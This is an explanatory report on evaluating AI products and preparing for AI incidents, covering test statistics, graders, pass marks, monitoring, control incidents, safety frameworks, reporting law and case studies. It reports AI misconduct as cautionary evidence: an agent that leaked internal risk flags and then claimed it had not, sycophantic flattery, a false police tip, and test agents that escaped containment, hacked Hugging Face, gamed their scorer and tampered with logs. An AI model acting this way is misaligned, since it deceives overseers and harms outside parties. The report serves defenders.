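For rare failures, both IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation's report give a figure that is far too low. They put the number of prompts needed to catch a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence at about 10,000. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is 0.9999^*n*, and this has to fall to 0.0001:

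*n* = ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,000

With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one failure is only 63%.

### Scoring the outcome and the steps

The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends scoring both what a system achieves and how it gets there. If the product follows a fixed procedure, the tester can check that it called the right tools in the right order. An agent that plans its own work may reach the goal by another acceptable route, so the tester should instead check milestones and the final state, such as whether a file has the right contents. In both cases, the tester should compare what the agent did with what it said it did.

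*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports on joint tests by two institutes, which each designed six of the 12 everyday office and customer-service tasks. Nobody attacked the agents during the tests. Each institute used its own software to run every task ten times with each of three unnamed models, for 720 runs in all. An AI judge scored each run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for correctness and some for safe handling of data.

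The table gives the share of runs that met every criterion. It leaves out 17 runs in Singapore's setup that hit a length limit.

| Setup and tasks | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's setup, Singapore's tasks | 16.7% | 58.3% | 23.3% |
| Singapore's setup, Korea's tasks | 21.4% | 36.4% | 19.2% |
| Korea's setup, Singapore's tasks | 15.0% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Korea's setup, Korea's tasks | 20.0% | 31.7% | 18.3% |

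These rates are low even though the models met 74% to 94% of the correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria. A run fails if the agent misses even one criterion. If a task had ten criteria and an agent met each one 90% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten in only about 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰). A report that gives only the share of criteria met can make a product look much more dependable than it is.

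One task closely resembles the shop chatbot's work. A pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which are confidential. In Singapore's setup, Models A and C met every correctness criterion in all ten runs but broke at least one safety criterion in each. Model B handled the data safely every time but was slightly less correct, so a tester who scored only correctness would have ranked it last.

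An agent's own report can't replace a record of its actions. In a refund task, an agent noted that it must not tell the customer about the internal risk flags on the account. It then included the flags in its message to the customer and reported that it had not revealed them.

An agent can also look safe because it did too little. For example, it can't leak data in an email it never sends. The institutes marked such criteria "not applicable", left them out of the safety score and reported how many there were. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes their first round, which tested different models. In Korea's runs, the weakest model met 60% of the safety criteria that applied, but 82% of its safety criteria did not apply.

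The test setup also affected the results. On Singapore's tasks, Model B met every criterion in 58% of runs in one setup and 35% in the other. The gap came from correctness, since the model was fully safe in at least 98% of runs in both setups. A buyer comparing two products should therefore have them tested in the same setup.

### Checking the grader and the simulated user

In the first round, people checked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the AI judge on 18% of the safety criteria. The judge often recorded a violation when an agent read sensitive information without disclosing it.

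In the second round, people and the judge agreed on 99.3% of all criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. The institutes had refined the tests, but the models and some tasks had changed too, so it isn't clear how much the refinement helped. The institutes recommend asking factual questions, such as whether any email contained an API key (a password for software), rather than whether any email contained "sensitive information".

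Even high agreement leaves some runs in doubt. One disagreement can change the verdict on a whole run, and in Singapore's sample, people and the judge agreed on every criterion in only 91.7% of runs. In one disputed run, an agent had to summarise software issues without revealing secrets, but it read only the issues' titles. The judge rated this as safe. The human reviewer marked the criterion "not applicable" because the agent had never seen the secrets it was supposed to protect.

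The institutes also used an AI model to play the user, and it made errors. When an agent said that it couldn't verify a flight booking, the simulated user made up a confirmation number. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user started behaving like an assistant and offered to help the agent. The model that played the user also graded the runs, so it may have missed its own mistakes. Testers can reduce this risk by using a different model as the judge and discarding runs in which the simulated user invents facts that affect the result.

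### Setting the pass marks

The team should set its pass marks before it sees any results. Both Singapore guides describe two kinds.

**Zero tolerance** suits outcomes that are unacceptable however well the product does otherwise. For the shop, one such outcome is giving a customer's address to a stranger. If this happens even once in testing, the team has to fix the cause and test again. IMDA says a pass means only that the developer has dealt with the known cases. The product may still fail in cases nobody tested.

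**Comparison** suits qualities for which no absolute number makes sense. The team can compare the product with the people who did the job before, an earlier version, the underlying model or similar products. For example, the shop might require the chatbot to give a wrong delivery date no more often than its staff do. If the team compares each release only with the previous one, ten slightly worse releases can add up to a large decline. Keeping one fixed version as a second reference prevents this.

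Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses both kinds. It has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe answers. A chatbot tested on all of them could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. In high-stakes cases, such as answers that could mislead citizens, a single failure therefore requires investigation whatever the overall score.

IMDA allows teams to adjust a pass mark after testing if they can justify it, for example because they have added another safeguard later in the system. This is reasonable, but a team under pressure to launch can easily abuse it. The team should record who approved the change and why, and should test the new safeguard on the cases that failed.

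### Why component results cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose that the chatbot's model follows 4% of malicious instructions and that a filter in front of it stops 95% of them. These numbers, and the others in this example, are invented. It is tempting to multiply 4% by the 5% that the filter misses and conclude that 0.2% get through. This is correct only if the two fail independently. The general formula is

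P(both fail) = P(model follows) × P(filter misses, given that the model would follow)

The second factor is the filter's miss rate on the instructions that fool the model, which may be much higher than its average. If the filter stops only 60% of those, 4% × 40% = 1.6% get through, eight times as many. The filter's overall score can be the same in both cases, as these counts for 1,000 malicious instructions show:

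| | Missed by the filter, and the model would follow | Missed by the filter, but the model would refuse | All missed by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 2 of 40 | 48 of 960 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Shared weakness | 16 of 40 | 34 of 960 | 50 of 1,000 |

Two safeguards are likely to share weaknesses when both are language models trained on similar examples. An instruction in polite legal wording, or in a language that neither model handles well, may get past both. Attackers make this worse because they keep trying until they find such an instruction.

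The tester knows from the two separate scores only that between 0% and 4% of malicious instructions get through. To find the actual rate, the tester needs to run the same instructions through the complete product and through each safeguard separately, and record which ones succeed against each. Safeguards that work in different ways, such as a filter and the restricted lookup tool, are less likely to fail on the same instructions.

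### Finding and fixing the fault

IMDA describes two ways to find the component at fault: testing a component by itself, or running the whole product with and without it. If the chatbot reveals an address, the tester should be able to tell from the log whether the lookup tool returned someone else's order or the output filter failed to remove the address. The first fault requires a tighter permission, and the second requires a better filter.

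In the Assurance Pilot, the testing firm Softserve evaluated a Changi General Hospital application that summarises patients' medical reports and recommends follow-up. Softserve compared the final output with an expert's answer. It also compared the facts that the model had extracted with the correct facts, and ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see what they implied. These checks help testers distinguish errors in extracting facts from errors in making recommendations, and find extraction errors even when the final recommendation is correct.

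Checks of this kind can also expose faults behind correct answers. A chatbot may retrieve the wrong document and still give the right refund period from the model's general knowledge, but that answer will be wrong once the shop changes its refund period. Testers need access to the intermediate steps to notice this fault. The lack of detailed records was a problem in four of the pilot's 17 cases.

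After a repair, the tester should rerun the failed cases, some reworded versions of them, and the ordinary cases. The reworded versions show whether the developer fixed the weakness or only the system's response to the exact wording in the test. The ordinary cases show whether a stricter filter now blocks genuine customers.

### Testing human oversight

Twelve of the 17 applications in the Assurance Pilot had a person in the loop, often to review the output before anyone acted on it. This safeguard can fail. IMDA warns that when there is a high volume of output, people get tired and trust the machine too much. Similarly, Doshi and colleagues say that people who see too many confirmation requests get into the habit of approving them.

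To measure how well reviewers catch bad actions, the tester can plant known bad actions among ordinary ones and count how many the reviewers catch. The reviewers should know that they will be tested but not when, and they should work at their normal speed and volume, because someone who checks ten cases carefully may miss problems in the three-hundredth case of a shift. The tester should also count how many good actions the reviewers reject and measure how long they take, since a correct objection is useless if the action, such as sending an email, has already happened.

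The number of planted cases matters as much here as in any other test. If reviewers catch 18 of 20, the 95% Wilson interval for their catch rate runs from 70% to 97%.

A reviewer and an agent can fail on the same case, just as a model and a filter can. In the refund task, a supervisor who read only the agent's report would have believed the customer never saw the risk flags. Reviewers should see the actual message, recipient and attachments. Some of the planted cases should come with a false but reassuring summary.

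The AI Verify Foundation suggests looking at where people ignore or overrule a product's output once it is in use. Frequent overruling may reveal a fault in the product. If reviewers never overrule the output, the product may be excellent, or they may have stopped checking it. Planting cases with known errors can show whether reviewers are still checking.

### Trials with real users

Real customers do things that testers and simulated users don't. They paste in whole email threads, share accounts with relatives and return to a question three days later. IMDA suggests piloting the system with a small group of early users and running A/B tests, which compare the results of giving different users different versions.

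The shop could first have its own staff place real orders through the chatbot, then offer it to a small share of customers during office hours, when someone can watch the conversations and turn the chatbot off. Seven of the 17 applications in the Assurance Pilot were at a similar stage, in beta or open only to selected users.

Before the trial, the shop should decide what would end it. The shop might stop the trial at once if one address leaks, and review it if complaints rise. Customers should know that they are talking to an AI system and how to reach a person.

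A/B tests work well for questions such as which version gives clearer answers. They are a poor way to find out whether a product leaks addresses, because every failure harms a real person. A small trial will also probably miss a rare failure. A leak that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a trial of 500.

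## Preparing for failures and watching for them after release

A shop's chatbot that leaks one address in every 10,000 conversations can pass a system evaluation and a trial with real users, then leak two addresses on its first full day. Unless the shop has prepared for such failures and watches for them, the leak continues until a customer complains. Test scores don't measure this work, but a shop that does it well may do less harm with a mediocre chatbot than a shop with an excellent chatbot and no monitoring.

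In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and their counterparts in four other countries published guidance for organisations on AI agents. The main advice, as quoted in TinyFish, a vendor's newsletter, is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for this by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

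### Commitments that developers make in advance

For the developer of a powerful model, preparation starts with the frontier safety framework. This is mainly a promise that if a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before going further. Some safeguards limit what users can get from the model, and others protect its weights from theft. Setting the condition early has the same purpose as setting a pass mark early.

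The three best-known frameworks differ in what happens after a model crosses a threshold.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) |
| Main thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research |
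| What follows from crossing one | Safeguards, and a published Risk Report arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | A safety case that the company's governance bodies must approve before release |
| If competitors do less | Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry | OpenAI may relax its requirements under stated conditions | Google DeepMind notes that some safeguards achieve much less unless the whole industry adopts them |

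Anthropic changed its approach most. Earlier versions of its policy committed the company to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards weren't ready. Version 3 dropped that general commitment and added regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the reporting but worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

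OpenAI's 2025 text is stricter on paper. In it, OpenAI says that if a model reaches the Critical level, it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had reached that level in cybersecurity. Judging that release requires knowing when OpenAI wrote the Critical standard, or whether it had changed the rule by then, since the company began rewriting its safety rules in the summer of 2026.

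Critics object that each company writes its own promise, decides whether it has kept it and can revise it. Defenders reply that a published promise gives employees, journalists and regulators something to hold the company to. California's SB 53 gives these promises some legal force. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and one that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the maximum fine per violation is only 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a developer counts as "large", and a developer can still weaken its framework as long as it explains why.

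### What counts as a control incident

Frameworks deal mostly with what happens before a failure. The most detailed official advice on handling failures is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The ten practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although the agencies say some may also suit deployers.

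Under one definition, a control incident is an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the task or keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

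A cybersecurity incident has an information system as its target, while a control incident has the AI system as its source. One event can be both, as these cases from the shop show.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the order database through the login page | No | Yes |
| The chatbot can't find an order, so it uses a staff password it came across and opens other customers' records | Yes | Yes |
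| The chatbot orders a costly replacement that nobody authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |
| An attacker's text in a delivery note makes the chatbot reveal an address | No, because an attacker instructed it | Yes |
| The chatbot tries the staff password, but a permission limit blocks it | Probably a near-miss | Possibly |

When it announced the practices, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The document also includes actions that affect nobody outside the company. A company should use this broader definition because it covers an agent that breaks its limits in a test environment, where the company can learn of the problem before anyone gets hurt.

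Excluding attacks also causes a practical problem. When the chatbot leaks an address, the engineer on call can't immediately tell whether it acted by itself or followed a planted instruction. The shop therefore needs one response plan for both cases, with the same alarm and off switch, and can classify the event later.

### Ten practices in five stages

The right-hand column of this table interprets the practices for an ordinary product.

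| Stage | Practices | What must exist before anything goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Limited permissions, stop controls, severity levels, named people, drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Alarms with an owner, and a record of how many planted failures they catch |
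| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity | Logs stored where the agent can't change them, and authority to stop the product |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting | Written conditions for restarting, and a named person who decides |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Contact lists, draft notices and a list of legal deadlines |

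The practices build on NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), so a company with a good security team already has much of what it needs. Most of the additions deal with software that pursues goals and may look for ways around obstacles.

### Prepare: permissions and stop controls

The agencies advise giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent should reach the network only through a monitored gateway, preferably to addresses on an approved list. Where possible, it should run on machines that the operator discards after one use, so that nothing it leaves behind affects the next run. The operator should also tell the agent clearly what it may and may not do. Instructions alone are not enough, and the agencies tell designers to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations.

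They also recommend a control policy, which lists scenarios and the response to each, and software to carry out the responses automatically. Automatic responses matter most when an agent can do harm faster than a person can read an alert. Under the shop's policy, the software might suspend the lookup tool and alert the engineer on call if the chatbot requests more than five orders in one conversation.

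Staff should be able to shut down parts of an AI system separately, as well as the whole system. If the only switch takes the whole chatbot offline, the person on call will hesitate to use it on the busiest shopping day of the year. A switch for the lookup tool alone lets the chatbot keep answering questions about opening hours while staff handle orders. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to draw a decision tree in advance that shows what they can isolate without breaking the rest of the business, and the consequences of doing nothing. He also recommends listing every account, key and service role that belongs to an AI system. Without that list, a team may stop the chatbot's main process but leave a second process running with a valid password.

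Teams should test these controls before relying on them. The agencies suggest having both people and AI systems try to break the controls, but using AI systems only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems.

### Prepare: severity levels, people and drills

Severity levels let an organisation decide in advance who acts and how fast. The agencies recommend them but leave a common scoring method to future work, so each organisation has to write its own method. The shop and the software company could start with three levels.

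| Level | Example | Who acts, and when | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A permission limit blocks the chatbot's request for a stranger's order | The product manager, next working day | Save the log and add the case to the tests |
| 2 | One customer sees another's address | The engineer on call, at once | Turn off the lookup tool |
| 3 | Several customers are affected, or nobody knows how many | The engineer on call, at once, and an executive within the hour | Take the chatbot offline and send customers to staff |

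If the engineer can't tell which level applies, they should use the higher one, because turning a tool back on is easier than recalling an address once it has been disclosed. For the same reason, many people should have authority to stop the product but very few to restart it. Each role needs a deputy and a phone number that someone will answer at night.

In a drill, the team rehearses a failure. A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through a scenario, takes an afternoon and usually shows where the plan is vague. A live drill tests whether the equipment works. The shop could insert a fake leak into the monitoring data late on a Saturday and record when the alarm sounded, when a person responded, when the lookup tool stopped and when the software company answered its phone. Those four times are better evidence of preparedness than the plan. They might show that the engineer responded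 in three minutes but then spent forty minutes finding someone who could log in.

Drills should include failures that don't involve an intruder. One scenario in the slides for In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) begins when a data scientist finds bias in a deepfake detection tool while officials are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. An ordinary security plan would help little here because nobody has broken in. In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, says that few organisations are prepared for AI failures.

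A readiness checklist from SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, includes two harder tests. The first is a drill with at least two severe incidents in the same week, which shows whether the plan depends on one tired expert. The second is whether a team that investigates with an AI model could switch to one under its own control, without having to buy it first, if the provider's safeguards blocked the evidence. They might block it because records of an attack can resemble a request for help with one.

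### Detect: monitors that someone has tested

To detect an incident, the organisation has to decide beforehand what normal activity looks like, which departures from it should raise an alarm, and who will respond. The monitor also needs testing, because a dashboard with no alerts looks the same whether nothing is wrong or the monitor has stopped receiving data. The simplest test is to plant a known failure every week and check whether it triggers the alarm.

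Many developers use AI systems to watch other AI systems. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Painter, METR's president, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI monitoring in their test environments because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reads the agencies' new guidance as warning against relying on AI monitors alone, although the passage quoted in support is about testing the controls. Experts who spoke to the same publication favoured a mix of human oversight, technical controls and AI. A mix is sensible because a monitor built on a model similar to the one it watches may miss the same cases.

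### Respond: stop the activity and keep the evidence

Stopping an agent can destroy the evidence of what it did, especially if it runs on a temporary machine. Continuously copying the logs elsewhere lets the shop stop the agent without losing that evidence. For each conversation, the logs should record the configuration, every input to the model, every tool call and its result, the reply and any human approval. The chatbot should not have permission to change these logs. SANS's checklist distinguishes a company that can prove nobody tampered with its records from one that has found no sign of tampering. Only the company with proof can rely on its logs when a regulator or customer disputes what happened.

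These logs contain the addresses the shop wants to protect, so few people should be able to read them and the shop should delete them on a schedule. But deleting everything after a week would destroy the evidence of a leak that takes a month to notice.

### Recover: conditions for restarting

Pressure to restart begins as soon as a product stops, so the conditions need to exist before then. For the shop, they could be these:

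- The team has found the cause and reproduced the failure in the test environment.
- The repaired product has passed its retests.
- The team has replaced any password the chatbot could have seen and reversed any change it made without permission.
- A monitor now exists that would have caught this failure.
- A named executive has read the remaining risks and signed the decision.

The last condition reflects the federal guidance, which, according to Johnson, calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause and restart, after hearing the risks. If the team can't find the cause, the shop could restart the chatbot without the lookup tool. This would make the chatbot somewhat less useful, but the limit would hold whatever the cause was.

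Recovery also includes helping the people harmed. The shop can't make an exposed address secret again, but it can warn the customer. A warning within the hour matters far more than an apology the next week to some customers, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner.

### Report: who hears about it

Practices 8 to 10 deal with affected parties, government and the public. Each needs a contact list and a draft notice, since teams write slowly and badly during an incident. Before launch, the shop, the software company and the laboratory should agree on who tells customers, so that none assumes another has done it. Near-misses are also worth reporting, at least to the builder, who may see the same blocked request at twenty shops and recognise a fault that would look like chance to any one shop.

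### The objection on behalf of third parties

The organisation that an escaped agent breaks into usually has no contract with the agent's operator and may never have heard of the test. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's guidance leaves such victims exposed.

The guidance supports part of this objection. The agencies do advise operators to set up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents, and practice 8 is about coordinating with those affected. But the practices are voluntary and written mainly for operators, so they give a victim no right to prompt notice, to the agent's logs or to payment for the clean-up. The operator also holds most of the evidence and has a commercial interest in how serious the event appears.

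The agencies' document is only technical advice for operators, and rights of this kind need a law or a contract. Other organisations therefore have to prepare for themselves. SANS suggests that they plan whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers if a vendor's internal test breaches their systems. The shop could put whom to call and what to request into its contract with the software company, but it has no contract with most of the developers whose agents might reach it.

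### Watching the product after release

Monitoring a released product involves different methods for different failures. Reading a random sample of conversations is good for finding problems that nobody expected. It is a poor way to catch rare ones. Suppose that the chatbot leaks an address in one of every 10,000 conversations and staff read 200 of the day's 20,000. Their chance of seeing a leak on any given day is

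1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

so on average they would need about 50 days, during which the chatbot would leak about 100 addresses. A simple program that compares every address in a reply with the addresses on the customer's own account could catch most of these leaks at once. Once a team knows which outcome it can't accept, it should build a check for that outcome and run it on every conversation.

Other failures appear only as a change in a rate. Suppose the shop normally gets an average of 20 complaints a day about wrong information. If complaints arrive independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, so an alarm set three standard deviations above the average sounds at 34 complaints. If a change to the instructions then raises the average to 30, the daily alarm has only about a one-in-four chance of sounding on any given day. A weekly alarm set the same way sounds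 at 176 (140 + 3√140), and since the new weekly average is 210, it will almost certainly sound after the first full week. The shop needs both alarms, because a weekly total would reveal a sudden failure too late. Real complaints also rise on Mondays and during sales, so the shop should base the limits on its own past data.

Complaints undercount failures that customers can't see. Anna, for example, doesn't know that the chatbot gave her address to a stranger. So the shop should also watch for blocked tool requests, unusual numbers of lookups, and cases where staff overrule the chatbot.

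### Changes that should trigger a new evaluation

Test results apply to one configuration in one kind of use, and either can change after launch.

| Change | Why old results may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model may refuse, reason or call tools differently | The full set of product tests, including attacks |
| New tool or wider permission | An error that once gave a wrong answer may now change a record | The hazard analysis, the limits on the tool and its stop control |
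| New instruction | A sentence that repairs one behaviour may alter another | Past failures and ordinary cases |
| New user group | Its members may use another language or be more vulnerable | Cases written for and with that group |
| New usage pattern | People rely on the product for something that nobody tested | Cases drawn from the new conversations |

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar rule for models. It requires a new assessment when a change, such as allowing fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding a major feature, means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

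The organisation decides on the first four changes in the table, so a release checklist can catch them, but a new usage pattern can appear without any such decision. For example, the shop may start selling vitamins, and a month later 3% of conversations are about whether customers can take them with their medicines. To notice this, the shop has to sort conversations by topic and decide in advance when to run a new evaluation, such as when any untested topic passes 1% of conversations. Until that evaluation is complete, the chatbot can pass such questions to a pharmacist.

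Running a full evaluation after every edited sentence would be too expensive, and teams would hide small edits to avoid it. The shop could instead run a short automatic test set after every change and save the full evaluation for the changes in the table that could affect an unacceptable outcome. A control incident or a serious near-miss should also trigger a full evaluation, because it means the earlier tests missed something.

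### Legal deadlines for reporting

Three sets of rules give deadlines for reporting AI incidents. All the periods below are maximums.

| | EU Code of Practice | Article 73 of the AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk systems | Frontier models |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days | 15 days, if it meets the law's definition |
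| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | No separate deadline | 15 days, if it meets the law's definition |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days | 15 days, if it meets the law's definition |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days, if it meets the law's definition |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 24 hours |
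| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The authority in the country where the incident happened | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| Follow-up | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution | A complete report may follow an initial one | No fixed schedule |

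SB 53's definition is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of the model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone may therefore fall outside the law, though this is plainly a control incident under the federal guidance.

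The deadlines also start at different moments. Under the Code, the period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, and under SB 53 it starts when the developer discovers the incident. Article 73 requires a report as soon as the provider establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within the periods in the table at the latest. Article 73 will matter in practice only from December 2027, when the postponed rules for the first high-risk systems take effect.

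Unlike those three, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers the shop's leaked address. The shop must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the shop learns of it at 6 p.m. on Friday, the report is due by 6 p.m. on Monday. The person who first hears of a possible leak should therefore write down the time, and the plan should name someone who can file a report over a weekend.

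### Plans for a national emergency

A company's plan assumes that the company can contain the failure, but several groups have started to plan for cases in which it can't. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) addresses situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. It calls for comprehensive emergency protocols before such an event.

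In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang and Kodama (2025) start from the system China already uses for other emergencies, which has four phases: prevention, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. They find that frontier safety frameworks fit the first two phases, and they recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to have such frameworks and to test for catastrophic risks. This proposal has the advantage of using existing officials and procedures. However, a framework that fits only prevention and monitoring gives an emergency service little help once a failure has spread beyond the developer.

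The United States is still working out who would do what in an AI incident. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing such incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists among future work updating the general incident response guidelines, improving how organisations share information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, has published a framework for responding to AI incidents across society as well as within single organisations, to keep businesses running.

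International arrangements are even vaguer. In the forum post *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a humanitarian worker with five years in emergency response asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency, who would speak to the public while many false messages were circulating, and who would keep governments in contact if normal communications failed. Humanitarian agencies settle such questions in advance because there is no time to negotiate them during a disaster.

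Deployers can prepare for one part of a large emergency, the shutdown of a widely used model, without waiting for governments. If a developer or an authority shuts one down, every product built on it stops at once, and all the customers of those products look for a replacement. The shop should test how many enquiries its staff can handle by working without the chatbot for a day.

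## How preparedness worked in four incidents

Outsiders seldom learn how well a company has prepared for failures until one happens. Companies and the people affected have published enough about four cases to compare them:

- In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, then withdrew it within days.
- In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing them.
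- Also in July 2026, one of Anthropic's Claude models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic reported the case in October, along with other unintended actions on real websites.
- In October 2026, agents in a test involving a company called Trajectory Labs acted against the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

| Incident | Began | Someone noticed | Ended | Those affected found out |
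|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | 28–29 April | 29 April, when OpenAI first explained it |
| Hugging Face break-in | About 9 July 2026 | By 16 July | 13 July | By 16 July; Hugging Face then alerted OpenAI |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | After 18 September | 18 July (a single message) | 7 October |
| Epoch AI's website | October 2026 | October or later | October | October or later |

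The last row gives only limits, so nobody can judge from it how fast anyone reacted.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with several changes, including a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they probably weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

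The model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model because of the users' reactions. It has since called that decision wrong.

The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because people often like flattery. OpenAI also used thumbs-up feedback both to train the update and to judge it, so the test shared a weakness with the training. The expert testers noticed the problem because they judged the conversations directly.

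The response was much better than the testing. The rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day. Staff watched the results over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Product builders can also combine a quick partial fix with a slower complete one, as long as they keep the previous configuration ready to run.

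OpenAI communicated less well. It had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it beforehand. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum copy of OpenAI's first explanation, dates from 29 April, five days after the rollout began. In it, the company blames the sycophancy on paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI then promised several changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
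- It would block a launch over faults such as deception or a bad personality, even if the A/B results looked good and the evidence came only from expert judgement.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update is good evidence of preparedness, although we know of it from OpenAI's own account, which gives no figure for how many people the update harmed. The promises are weaker evidence. A reviewer should check whether OpenAI has since held back a launch because expert testers disliked the model's behaviour.

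### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running experimental models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to stay inside its own sealed environment, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face over several days. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done.

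About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Within four hours, the agents developed a cheat for the whole of ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. But a reader's comment on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, quotes one agent that judged another agent's activity malicious and refused to take part.

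**What OpenAI knew beforehand.** OpenAI knew that its models were good at hacking, since it was testing them for that skill. It also had reason to expect cheating on the test. According to OpenAI's account, as summarised in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and an agent that can't solve a task honestly has more reason to look for another way to score. The agents' hacking skill also meant they could take the cheating outside the test environment.

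Accounts differ on when the attack began and ended. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a log of such cases, describes five days of activity ending on 13 July, based on Hugging Face's technical report. The research group Transluce dates the attack to 9–13 July in its timeline, while California says in its lawsuit that it lasted roughly two and a half days. The sources may be counting from different stages of the attack.

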